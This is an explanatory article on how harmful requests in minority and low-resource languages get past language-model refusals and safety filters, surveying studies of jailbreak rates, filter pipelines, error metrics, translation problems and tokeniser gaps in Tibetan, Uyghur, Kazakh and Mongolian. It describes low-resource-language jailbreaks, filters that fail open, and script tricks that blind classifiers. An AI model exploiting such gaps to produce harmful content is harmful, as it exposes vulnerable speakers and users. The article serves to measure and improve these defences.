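# Harmful content in minority languages: how it gets past the safety filters of language models, and how it can be detected

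## The filters around a language model and the languages they serve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write replies to what users type. Some users ask for things that could hurt somebody, and an innocent question sometimes gets a harmful answer, so the companies that run these models use two kinds of protection. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Safety filters, or guardrails, are separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes. Developers built most of this protection on English, Mandarin and a few other languages with plenty of digital text, and harmful content in Tibetan, Uyghur, Hausa or Amharic gets past it more often.

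### The path of a request

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, rents out language models through a service called Bedrock. In *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS describes how the service filters a chatbot's conversations. An input filter checks the user's question against every policy that the chatbot's operator has switched on. If the question breaks a policy, the service discards the model's run and sends the user a message that the operator wrote beforehand. Otherwise, the model's response goes to an output filter, which applies the operator's policies again. If the response breaks one, the service replaces it with the prepared message or, if the problem is personal data, masks the offending part. A response that passes reaches the user unchanged.

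The input filter receives only the request, so it has to estimate what kind of response would follow. The model receives the request and the operator's instructions, but it refuses in ordinary text, which other software can't act on as a verdict. The output filter receives the response, which is better evidence of harm than the request, but it may not receive the request itself. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) gave their output filter only the response.

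Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment gives an idea of how much each part blocks in English. They ran 970 prompts through a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and counted how many stopped at each stage. Of these, 720 were harmful and 250 only sounded harmful (how to choke an opponent in judo, for instance). On its own, the model answered 527 of the harmful prompts, or 73%. Adding an input filter cut that to 17 but raised the number of harmless prompts left unanswered from 3 to 27. They also tried a tiered arrangement that blocked prompts with a high harm score, passed those with a low one, and checked the model's response only for the prompts in between. With this arrangement, the input filter stopped 662 prompts, the model refused 15 of the rest, and the output filter stopped 13 responses, six of them harmless. The remaining 280 prompts got an answer, and 40 of them were harmful.

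So the input filter provided nearly all of the protection. This is partly due to the choice of model, since a large commercial one would probably refuse far more. The label "answered" is also loose, because it only means that the response contained no stock refusal phrase. When a co-author read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts, six were safe. Still, if the input filter in a system like this one cannot handle a language, there is very little other protection against harmful prompts in that language.

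OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards for the Astra model, including refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and "offline detection", which looks for abuse outside the live conversation and so does not hold back the response. Instead of blocking, a filter can pass a suspicious request to the model with a warning attached, or trigger a rewrite of the harmful parts of the response. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, also covers systems that work in these ways.

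Filters can also fail to run. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the service completes the request without filtering, and only an error message in the returned data shows that this happened. When the service sends a response piece by piece, the user may read the beginning before the filter cuts off the rest.

### What the filters look for

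Microsoft's filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Violence includes weapons, terrorism and stalking, and self-harm includes eating disorders. The filter also rates severity as safe, low, medium or high, because text can mention a subject without being harmful. For example, a history lesson that uses hate-related terms counts as safe. Microsoft's default policies set the threshold at medium for all four categories.

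Other developers define harmful content more broadly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists nine categories, including non-violent crime, personal information, copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics". It defines the political category as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or cause social harm. What this category covers depends a good deal on who decides what is demonstrably false.

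The right label for a prompt can depend on place as well as language. In *TWGuard*, a study of filters for Taiwan, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) point out that a prompt about same-sex marriage may need a different label in Singapore than in Taiwan, although people speak Mandarin in both. The Qwen Team handles such cases with a third label, "controversial", which the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Some apparent filter errors are therefore disagreements about policy. If a filter flags a political question in Tibetan, an outsider cannot tell whether the filter malfunctioned or did what its operator wanted, unless the operator has published the policy.

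### Word lists, classifiers and guard models

The oldest kind of filter is a word list, which flags any text that contains a listed word. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) notes that such lists fail when people paraphrase, disguise a word or write in dialect. They also ignore context. *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) gives the example of the Basque word *uso*, which means "dove" but is also a homophobic insult. A word list must either flag every use of *uso*, including the harmless ones, or miss the insult. Someone who knows the language also has to write the list.

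A trained classifier learns from example texts with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and gives each new text a score. *CREST* (2025), a typical recent example, is built on XLM-R, a model that Meta had already trained on text in about 100 languages. Its developers added a final layer with two outputs, safe and unsafe, and trained the result on safety examples in 13 languages. They intended it to work in all 100 through cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned from data in one language to another. This approach is fairly new. Nicholas and Bhatia wrote in 2023 that five years earlier, social media companies generally trained a separate classifier for every language and every type of harm. A single model is much cheaper, but it also allows a company to claim to cover a language without collecting examples in it.

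A guard model is any model trained to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Strictly, this includes classifiers like CREST, but many guard models are themselves language models, including the main version of Qwen3Guard. It receives written instructions, a list of categories and the conversation, then writes a verdict that gives the severity, the category and, for a response, whether the chatbot refused. A second version judges the response token by token (a word or piece of a word) while the chatbot is still writing. A guard model built on a language model can apply a policy in some detail, but it can read a language no better than that underlying model.

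### Minority languages and low-resource languages

A minority language is one that a minority of a country's people speak. A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or translation software for training models. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters a lot for filters.

In China, Korean is a minority language with abundant data, while Tibetan and Uyghur are both minority and low-resource. *CINO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a language model for the country's minority languages, reports how much text each language has in CC-100, the web collection used to train XLM-R. Korean has 54 GB, more than the 46.9 GB of Simplified Chinese. Uyghur has 0.4 GB, and Tibetan has none, although at least several million people speak it.

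Nicholas and Bhatia count Vietnamese, Bengali and Farsi among the lower-resource languages, though they are national languages with tens or hundreds of millions of speakers. The label can also go out of date. AWS, for example, has now tuned its content filter specifically for several languages, including Vietnamese.

Languages with more data mostly get better filter coverage. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* puts Korean in the best category, "tuned and tested", but does not list Tibetan or Uyghur, and AWS warns that its guardrails are "ineffective" in languages it does not support. Its word filters work only in English, French and Spanish. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, but not Korean. For other languages, Microsoft says that quality "might vary" and advises customers to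 do their own testing.

This language support is recent. AWS announced support for Spanish and French in December 2024, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages* (2024), and for up to 60 languages in June 2025, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025).

A filter can support many languages but be trained very unevenly across them. The Qwen Team lists 119 supported languages and dialects for Qwen3Guard, but Chinese and English make up almost half of its safety training data and Korean another 9.9%. All languages outside the thirteen with the most data share 5.6%, so the filter depends on cross-lingual transfer for most of the 119.

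### What a language bypass is, and whom it affects

A language bypass occurs when harmful content that the system would have stopped in English gets through because the request or response is in a language the safeguards handle less well. The input filter may pass the request, the model may fail to refuse it, or the output filter may pass the response.

Some people look for the gap in protection on purpose, while others encounter it because they are writing in their own language. Dan and colleagues take this distinction from Deng and others (2024), who called the two cases intentional and unintentional. The distinction affects how much protection is enough. Someone looking for a gap can choose the language, so against that person the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest language. A Hausa speaker who asks about self-harm gets only the protection that exists in Hausa, however good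 the average is across fifty other languages.

A filter can also make the opposite error and block harmless text, which hurts ordinary speakers. Nicholas and Bhatia report that a social media classifier with few examples of one Arabic dialect misclassified words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which led to mass removal of posts by and for LGBTQ people. The same kind of mistake in a chatbot's filter would deny people answers to legitimate questions.

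### How to measure a filter's errors

A filter can give each text a harm score between 0 and 1 and flag the texts that score above a threshold. The table shows invented results for such a filter at three thresholds, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts.

| Threshold | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Miss rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
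| 0.2 | 95 | 40 | 5% | 95% | 40% | 70% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 20% | 80% | 10% | 89% | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 2 | 40% | 60% | 2% | 97% | 0.74 |

Take the middle row. The filter flags 80 of the 100 harmful texts, so its recall is 80%, and its miss rate (also "false-negative rate") is the remaining 20%. It flags 10 of the 100 harmless texts, a false-positive rate of 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: 80 out of 90, or 89%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, as

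F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful texts flagged, FP the harmless texts flagged and FN the harmful texts missed. Here that is 160/190, or 0.84. Some papers give macro-F1 instead, which is the average of this figure and the same calculation for the harmless texts (0.85 in this row).

Raising the threshold makes a filter block fewer harmless texts but miss more harmful ones, and the size of this tradeoff depends on the texts. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, the prompts from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, had an average score of 0.98, and the filter stopped them at almost any threshold. The harmful prompts from XSTest, which pairs them with similar-looking harmless ones, averaged 0.87, and many more of them got through as the threshold rose.

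AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. Chance gives 0.5. AUC can be roughly estimated from the table by counting the correctly ordered pairs among all 10,000. Sixty harmful texts score above 0.8 and 98 harmless ones score below it, which makes 5,880 correct pairs. The 20 harmful texts between 0.5 and 0.8 score above 90 harmless ones (1,800 pairs), and the 15 between 0.2 and 0.5 score above 60 (900 pairs). In another 1,030 pairs both texts fall in the same band, and half of those count as correct. The total is 9,095, for an AUC of about 0.91.

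Two of these measures are easy to misread. A filter that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero, so *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of guard models, highlights low false-positive rates only for models with a recall of at least 0.5. Precision depends on how common harmful texts are. Half the texts in the table are harmful, while Chu and colleagues kept the unsafe share of their Taiwanese data at 7.18% to match the share earlier researchers had found in real conversations. At that share, the filter in the middle row would flag about 57 harmful and 93 harmless texts in every thousand, and its precision would drop from 89% to 38%.

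None of these figures carries over from one language to another. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another multilingual guard model, warns that a guard can have a strong F1 in English and degrade sharply elsewhere. Suppose the filter in the table gives lower scores to everything in some other language, so that a text that would score 0.8 in English scores 0.5. At an unchanged threshold of 0.5, it now misses 40 harmful texts instead of 20 and raises 2 false alarms instead of 10. An operator could easily mistake the drop in false alarms for an improvement. The order of the texts is the same, though, so the AUC is still 0.91, and a lower threshold for that language would restore the old result. If the AUC has fallen to near 0.5, no threshold will help.

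## How often models' own refusals fail in low-resource languages

When a chatbot fails to refuse a harmful request in a low-resource language, the output filter may receive a complete harmful answer, or it may receive garbled or irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers assess four small open models' responses to prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. One response, from Mistral, complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. In other responses, the models repeated themselves or copied the prompt. Qwen2.5 drifted from Twi into French, Wolof or Yoruba and corrupted the Amharic script, and AfriqueQwen put Bible verses into its Twi answers.

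The output filter therefore has to pick out harmful responses from many nonsensical ones, and it makes errors too. The amount of harmful content that reaches the filter depends on how often the model fails to refuse. Estimates of that failure rate range from a few percent to over 80%.

### Failure rates since 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) got harmful answers from GPT-4 to fewer than 1% of their requests in English. When they tried several low-resource languages, about 79% of the requests worked in at least one of them.

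Recent results conflict. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 572 translated harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. In one low-resource language, Llama 3.1 complied with 82.9% of the prompts and Qwen2.5 with 74.9%.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports much lower figures. It used MultiJail, a test set that Deng and colleagues introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). MultiJail has 315 English prompts in 18 categories of harm, translated into nine other languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Javanese. Every model had its lowest failure rate in English. But across four low-resource languages, only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts,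 and its highest rate was 17.4%. The paper attributes the lower figures to recent improvements in safeguards.

The difference between 83% and 17% does not establish a trend over time, because the two studies used different models, prompts and methods of judging responses. In one, researchers translated the responses into English and ran a classifier on them. In the other, researchers read every response themselves.

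Results can also vary widely within one study. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports three sets of refusal rates. In one, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 82.5% in a medium-resource language to 22.9% in a low-resource one, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1% to 9%. In another, for the same two languages, refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 93.5% to 86.2%.

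### Separating the causes of a failure

A model might answer a harmful prompt in Thai because it is bad at refusing in any language, because that prompt is hard to refuse in any language, because it handles Thai poorly in general, or because something goes wrong with that particular prompt in Thai. A raw failure rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. They treated language models as the pupils and safe responses as correct answers.

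In their equation, the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. The four main quantities are:

- θ, the model's general robustness
- β, the hardness of the prompt in English
- γ, the difficulty of the language across all models and prompts
- τ, the gap that remains for one particular prompt in one particular language.

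The term δ adjusts a model's robustness in a given language, and α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so its γ, τ and δ are zero.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let α be 1, the model's robustness 2 and the prompt's hardness −1. In English, the expression in square brackets is 3, and the model responds safely 95% of the time. In a language with a difficulty of 0.5, it is 2.5, which gives 92%. If the prompt also has a gap of 2 in that language, perhaps because of a bad translation, it falls to 0.5, which gives only 62%. A developer who saw only the 62% might retrain the model on the whole language, even though the problem was with a single prompt.

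Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of them at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every MultiJail prompt ten times in all ten languages, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded them. On a sample of 300, its verdicts of safe or unsafe matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97%. Repeating the prompts was worthwhile because models were more likely to refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next when it was in a low-resource language.

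If many prompts go wrong in Thai, the equation can attribute this either to Thai as a whole or to a separate gap for each prompt. To limit this ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language, and assumed that most other gaps were small. In simulated data where gaps made prompts harder as often as easier, at most 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When half the prompts had a gap and every gap made the prompt harder, 60% were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. In simulations that resembled the real data, between 3% and 27% were wrong. The split between a language's difficulty and the gaps of individual prompts is therefore only approximate.

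After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 34% to 44% of the non-anchor prompts were still harder than in English in the two languages with the least data, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven. The largest gaps were mostly for physical harms such as theft and weapons, and gaps were smaller for more abstract subjects such as discrimination. The equation also predicted results in a language the researchers had left out of the fitting, with an AUC of 0.875, while predictions from each language's average failure rate were no better than chance.

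Zhang and colleagues also found that 43% of the configurations moved by ten places or more when ranked by estimated robustness instead of raw failure rate. Welo Data, a vendor of multilingual training data, studied ten models in 79 languages and published an earlier version of the study in a press release carried by CIO Dive (2025). Its *Multilingual AI Infrastructure* reports that the rate of unsafe responses was four to five times as high in low-resource languages as in English. Any ranking of the ten models by such rates would also be unstable, because it would depend on the mix of prompts and languages as well as on the models.

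### Models that failed more often in English

Earlier research led people to expect that models would fail most often in low-resource languages, and many GPT configurations did. However, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Together, the Grok configurations gave unsafe responses to 22% of the English prompts, compared with 12% to 15% of the prompts in the three low-resource languages.

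In the equation, these models have a positive δ outside English. In the invented example, a δ of 1 would raise the share of safe responses in the other language from 92% to 97%, above the 95% for English.

The figure of 22 is inflated because it includes the same model several times at different levels of randomness. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, six of 16 models showed the pattern, and four of those six were versions of Grok. Most of the 16 were small, cheap models such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the companies' largest models may behave differently.

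A model can appear safe because it doesn't understand the prompt. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's responses in English and the three low-resource languages for signs of this and found them in 2.2% of responses. Removing those responses changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

Another possible explanation is that the prompts work best in English, their original language. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, because all the models received the same prompts and only some families showed the reversal. They repeated the experiment with another test set, XSafety, and 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English. But XSafety is also translated from English, so it can't rule out the objection. The group that did worst in English also changed, with eight GPT configurations added and eight fewer Grok configurations. The reversal seems to be real, but which models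 show it depends partly on the test.

### Literal and localised prompts in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues looked inside the models for the cause of failed refusals. They started with Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that a chatbot should refuse. They translated the questions into four languages with Google Translate and had native speakers correct the results to produce a literal version. The native speakers then rewrote each question as people in their community might put it, with local references and idioms but the same harmful intent. The resulting dataset, LoDNA, contains both versions.

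As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Oppong and colleagues averaged the hidden states of harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. Earlier research had linked this difference, the "refusal direction", to whether a model refuses. The same subtraction for Hausa prompts gives a second difference, and the two can be compared with the formula

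retained component = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%,

where r_en is the difference for English and r_L the one for the other language.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two to show how the formula works. If the English difference is (2, 0) and the Hausa difference is (0.2, 1.5), the retained component is 0.4/4, or 10%. The Hausa difference is still about three-quarters as large as the English one, so the model does separate harmful Hausa prompts from safe ones, but mostly along the second number. If its refusals depend on the first number, it will rarely refuse harmful prompts in Hausa.

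Oppong and colleagues report the retained component for 12 combinations of model and language at one of the middle layers. It was between −8% and 9% in 11 of them and about 27% in the other, Swahili in Llama. A negative value means the difference points slightly the opposite way from English.

Cultural adaptation had little effect on this measure. The localised prompts had a lower retained component than the literal ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than about three percentage points. Most of the English signal was already missing from the literal translations.

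The researchers also calculated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase. The average was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. This measure misses refusals in unusual wording or in an unexpected language, and a model that produces broken text will score low on it whatever its safety training. It also fits the hidden-state results poorly, because the language for which Oppong and colleagues report the weakest transfer had a refusal probability of nearly 4%, compared with about 0.2% for the other three.

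All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none had explicit safety training in African languages. LoDNA therefore tests how far English safety training carries over by itself in small models, and larger models may do better.

Other researchers interpret such failures differently. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* claims that languages share one refusal direction, but only those in which the model already refuses reliably. It classifies the language with the 82.9% compliance rate as "safety-misaligned", so it may conflict with LoDNA less than it first appears to. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* argues that the models represent the harm but fail to act on it. The retained component can't settle whether this is right, because it would be low either way.

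### A weak training signal as the explanation

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that draws on 207 studies, attributes the failure of refusals in low-resource languages to the way developers train models to refuse. In a common method, a separate reward model scores possible responses, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. According to Lucas and colleagues, reward models give the better of two responses the higher score only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance. If a reward model scores a harmful answer above a refusal about half the time, training with it in that language will not teach the chatbot to refuse. Lucas and colleagues conclude that developers should introduce safety earlier, while the model is first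 learning from large amounts of text.

*The Language Barrier* (2024) translated a collection of human preferences between responses into several languages and trained a model on it. Training in a high-resource language made the model less harmful, but training in a low-resource language helped little or not at all. *MPO* (2025) measured the difference between the rewards for a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. In three open models, this difference was smaller in lower-resource languages and gave some indication of how often a model failed in each language.

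Twenty-two of Zhang and colleagues' configurations did not fail most often in low-resource languages, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if reward models perform near chance, a chatbot may still refuse, because refusals can carry over from English. Outside the Grok family, every configuration in Zhang and colleagues' study responded safely to at least 88% of prompts across the ten languages.

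A weaker version of the explanation may still hold. Developers train chatbots both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and both kinds of training may have less effect outside English. If a company emphasized helpfulness more than refusals in its English training, its model might comply with harmful requests more readily in English than in Javanese. Zhang and colleagues mention different priorities for helpfulness and safety as a possible reason for the reversal. However, they tested only closed models, whose training outsiders can't inspect, and they don't claim to know the mechanism. For now, the reward-model figures are better evidence that extra training in a low-resource language helps little than evidence of how often a commercial model will fail in that language.

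### Bad translations and incoherent answers

All these rates depend on how accurately the prompts were translated. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 MultiJail translations for Zhang and colleagues and found noticeable problems in 11%, although native speakers were supposed to have translated the test set. In one Bengali prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and in another, illegal drugs had become medicine. A model that responds reasonably to the altered question may be recorded as failing.

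Six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in gaps overall, so correcting the translations would remove some extreme cases and leave most of the pattern. Some prompts are less effective even when translated perfectly. The native speakers examined 30 accurate translations with very large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12. For example, one prompt asked for someone's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

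Some of the English prompts were poor tests. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless on their face. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model that refused to answer would have scored as safe.

Incoherent answers usually make a model look safer than it is. Yong, Menghini and Bach found lower attack success rates in some low-resource languages because more of GPT-4's answers were unclear. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts, refuses 40, gives harmful answers to 30 and produces gibberish for the other 30. Its failure rate is 30% if all responses are counted, but 43% if only coherent ones are. If the next version writes the language better, some of the gibberish will become usable harmful answers, and the failure rate will rise even though the model refuses just as often. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026)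 likewise warns that tests in unfamiliar languages often confuse poor safety with poor grammar.

The measured failure rates also depend on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%.

The way researchers select prompts also affects the measured failure rate. For *TukaBench* (2026), a test of African languages, people based in Nigeria wrote prompts about local politics, conflicts and social harms. The developers then removed the prompts that GPT-5.2 refused trivially. This makes the test more demanding, so its failure rates will tend to be higher than those from an unfiltered set like MultiJail, and the two sets of rates are not comparable.

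### What the benchmarks leave out

In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. Of these, 27 test safety and ten test general abilities. Only seven of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the general ones. Researchers evidently know how to collect native text in these languages, but they have seldom done so to test safety.

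Only eight of the 37 benchmarks consist entirely of text by native authors. Most combine native text with translated or machine-generated material. Mustafa and Wu also found that few harm categories came from local circumstances, and that many benchmarks report averages that hide differences between languages. Their recommendations include covering dialects and code-switching (mixing languages in one text), and paying equal attention to harmless prompts that a system wrongly blocks. A benchmark without harmless prompts would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything in Hausa.

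Mustafa and Wu rated each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on nine features, and the totals ranged from 3 to 14 out of a possible 18. These scores are fairly rough. When a second person independently rated 12 of the benchmarks, the two ratings for a feature matched only 51% of the time.

Another review, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), covers 51 benchmarks of all kinds and calls safety coverage for low-resource languages "effectively nonexistent". According to Mustafa and Wu, safety tests largely omit Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa. Neither MultiJail nor LoDNA includes Tibetan or Uyghur, so they give no failure rate for either language.

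## Whether a filter can read the language at all

Before a filter can determine whether a text is harmful, it must handle the text's language and script, split the text into pieces, and extract their meaning. An error at any of these steps can cause later steps to miss harmful content, even if the filter detects such content well in English.

Evidence from Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian, four minority languages of China, shows where the errors occur. Tens of millions of people speak these languages, but little digital text exists in them. Most of the evidence comes from tests of chat models, which are relevant to filters because many guard models are language models with extra training.

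### Identifying the language

A language identifier takes a text and returns the name of a language, often with a probability. A service can use the result to choose a filter, a translation program or a threshold. If the identifier labels a Kazakh message as Uyghur, the message goes to tools for Uyghur, which may miss harmful content because they can't process Kazakh. A single multilingual filter doesn't need an identifier to run, but its developers still need one to sort their training data.

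Uyghur and Kazakh are easy to confuse because in China both use Arabic-based scripts. *MC²* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examined the Uyghur parts of two large web collections by checking which language each website used. It found that 16% of the text labelled Uyghur in CulturaX, and 33% in OSCAR, was Kazakh or Arabic. CulturaX lists no Kazakh in Arabic script, but *MC²* recovered 65 MB of it from the Uyghur part. A filter trained on such data would learn a mixture of languages as Uyghur, and a Uyghur test set drawn from it would partly measure how well the filter handles Kazakh.

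MC², a collection of texts in languages including Tibetan, Mongolian, Uyghur and Kazakh, comes mainly from websites whose language had been checked by hand. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) used 101 of its texts to test ten open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, six from Chinese developers and four from Western ones. The test asked each model to name the language of a text, and accepted any answer that contained the right name. Most models identified at least 75% of the Tibetan and Mongolian texts. Most could not identify Uyghur, although Meta's Llama 3 did well, and all were bad at Kazakh.

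The script probably explains much of this. Few other languages use Tibetan or traditional Mongolian letters, so a model can recognise Tibetan or Mongolian without understanding a word. To tell Uyghur from Kazakh, it has to know something about the languages themselves. A dedicated identifier may do better than these chat models. A model may also understand part of a text even if it can't name the language.

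### Languages with more than one script

People in Kazakhstan write Kazakh mostly in Cyrillic letters, while Kazakhs in China use Arabic ones. Mongolian is split in a similar way between Cyrillic in Mongolia and the traditional vertical script in China. To a language model, the two versions of a word are different strings of characters with nothing in common. A filter that "supports Kazakh" may therefore have learned only the Cyrillic version, in which case a threat in Arabic script would look to it like text in an unfamiliar language. (People who type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters can cause a similar problem.)

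The table shows how much text Zhang, Tao and colleagues found in each script. The figure for Uyghur in CulturaX excludes the misidentified text.

| Language | Script in China | CulturaX, same script | CulturaX, Cyrillic | MC² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | Tibetan | 718 MB | – | 2.2 GB |
| Uyghur | Arabic-based | 338 MB | – | 736 MB |
| Kazakh | Arabic-based | none listed | 18 GB | 937 MB |
| Mongolian | Traditional Mongolian | none listed | 12 GB | 970 MB |

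Cyrillic Mongolian text is plentiful, but converting it into the traditional script produced poor training data when researchers tried it. They trained one copy of XLM-R on 900 MB of text that software had converted from Cyrillic and another on the same amount of real traditional Mongolian, then measured how well each predicted real text it had not seen. The copy trained on real text improved steadily, while the other became much worse as training went on. The two scripts don't match letter for letter, so the right spelling depends on context, and the only open-source conversion tool made many mistakes.

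Kazakh is easier, because fixed rules can convert one script into the other perfectly. But the two communities also write about different things. The researchers trained one model on each script and asked both models 25 questions, each with one answer that fitted China and one that fitted Kazakhstan, such as which currency people use "here". The model trained on Arabic script chose the answer that fitted China 84% of the time, while the model trained on Cyrillic chose the answer that fitted Kazakhstan only 56% of the time. This is weak evidence, because there were only 25 questions and they were translated by software, but it is plausible that a filter trained on text from Kazakhstan would miss local names and slang from China.

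Conversion may be more useful in the opposite direction. An operator whose filter can process Kazakh in Cyrillic script could convert incoming Arabic-script messages to Cyrillic before filtering them. The filter would still lack local knowledge, but it would at least receive words that appeared in its training data.

### Cutting the text into tokens

A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from a large sample of text, so common English words get a token each, while a language that barely appears in the sample gets few tokens or none.

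A typical tokeniser splits the sentence "I am a student." into five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. In Tibetan, the sentence is ང་སློབ་མ་ཡིན། (*nga slob ma yin*). A tokeniser with a good Tibetan vocabulary could split it into four tokens, for "I", "student", "am" and the closing stroke. A tokeniser with no Tibetan vocabulary can handle the sentence in two main ways.

Some tokenisers fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Tibetan character takes three. The Tibetan sentence has 13 characters, counting vowel signs and the dots between syllables, so it becomes 39 tokens, each a third of a character. No information is lost, but the model has to reassemble the words from fragments, which it can learn to do only from a lot of Tibetan text. Long token lists also fill up a filter's input. A filter that accepts 512 tokens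 at a time can process about 100 sentences like this one in English, but only 13 in Tibetan. Unless the operator splits longer messages into parts, the filter doesn't check the rest.

Other tokenisers, including XLM-R's, replace characters they don't know with an "unknown" marker. A greeting and a threat may both turn into little more than these markers, and nothing later in the system can recover the difference. According to Zhang, Tao and colleagues, XLM-R's vocabulary has three Tibetan tokens and five Mongolian ones, compared with more than 14,000 in Arabic script. CREST, the safety classifier built on XLM-R, would therefore receive almost no information about the content of a Tibetan text, but would still label it "safe" or "unsafe".

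The problem is partly fixable. The researchers added 3,000 tokens per language to XLM-R and trained it further on MC². They then taught it to sort texts into ten topics, using only Chinese examples, and tested it on the four minority languages. Compared with the original XLM-R, accuracy rose from 32% to 53% in Tibetan and from 44% to 73% in Mongolian. It rose less in Kazakh, from 36% to 40%. In Uyghur, the only one of the four languages in XLM-R's original training data, accuracy was already 86% and rose to 88%. Both models received the same Chinese topic examples, so the gains came from reading the languages better. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new tokens from that of the extra text.

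### Understanding the sentence

The model computes a representation of the text's meaning from the tokens, and the filter's classification depends on that representation. A model that recognises the Tibetan word for "knife" but not the rest of the sentence can't distinguish a recipe from a threat.

Wang and colleagues tested understanding with Belebele, a set of 900 reading questions with four possible answers each. Most models scored close to 25% in Tibetan, the score expected from guessing, even though most of them could recognise the language. So a service could identify a Tibetan message correctly, send it to the filter meant for Tibetan, and get a verdict no better than a guess.

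Chinese companies' models read China's minority languages about as badly as Western models did, and had an advantage only in Mandarin. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers everywhere optimise for the same international benchmarks. Alibaba, for instance, tested Qwen2.5 on Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, but not on China's minority languages.

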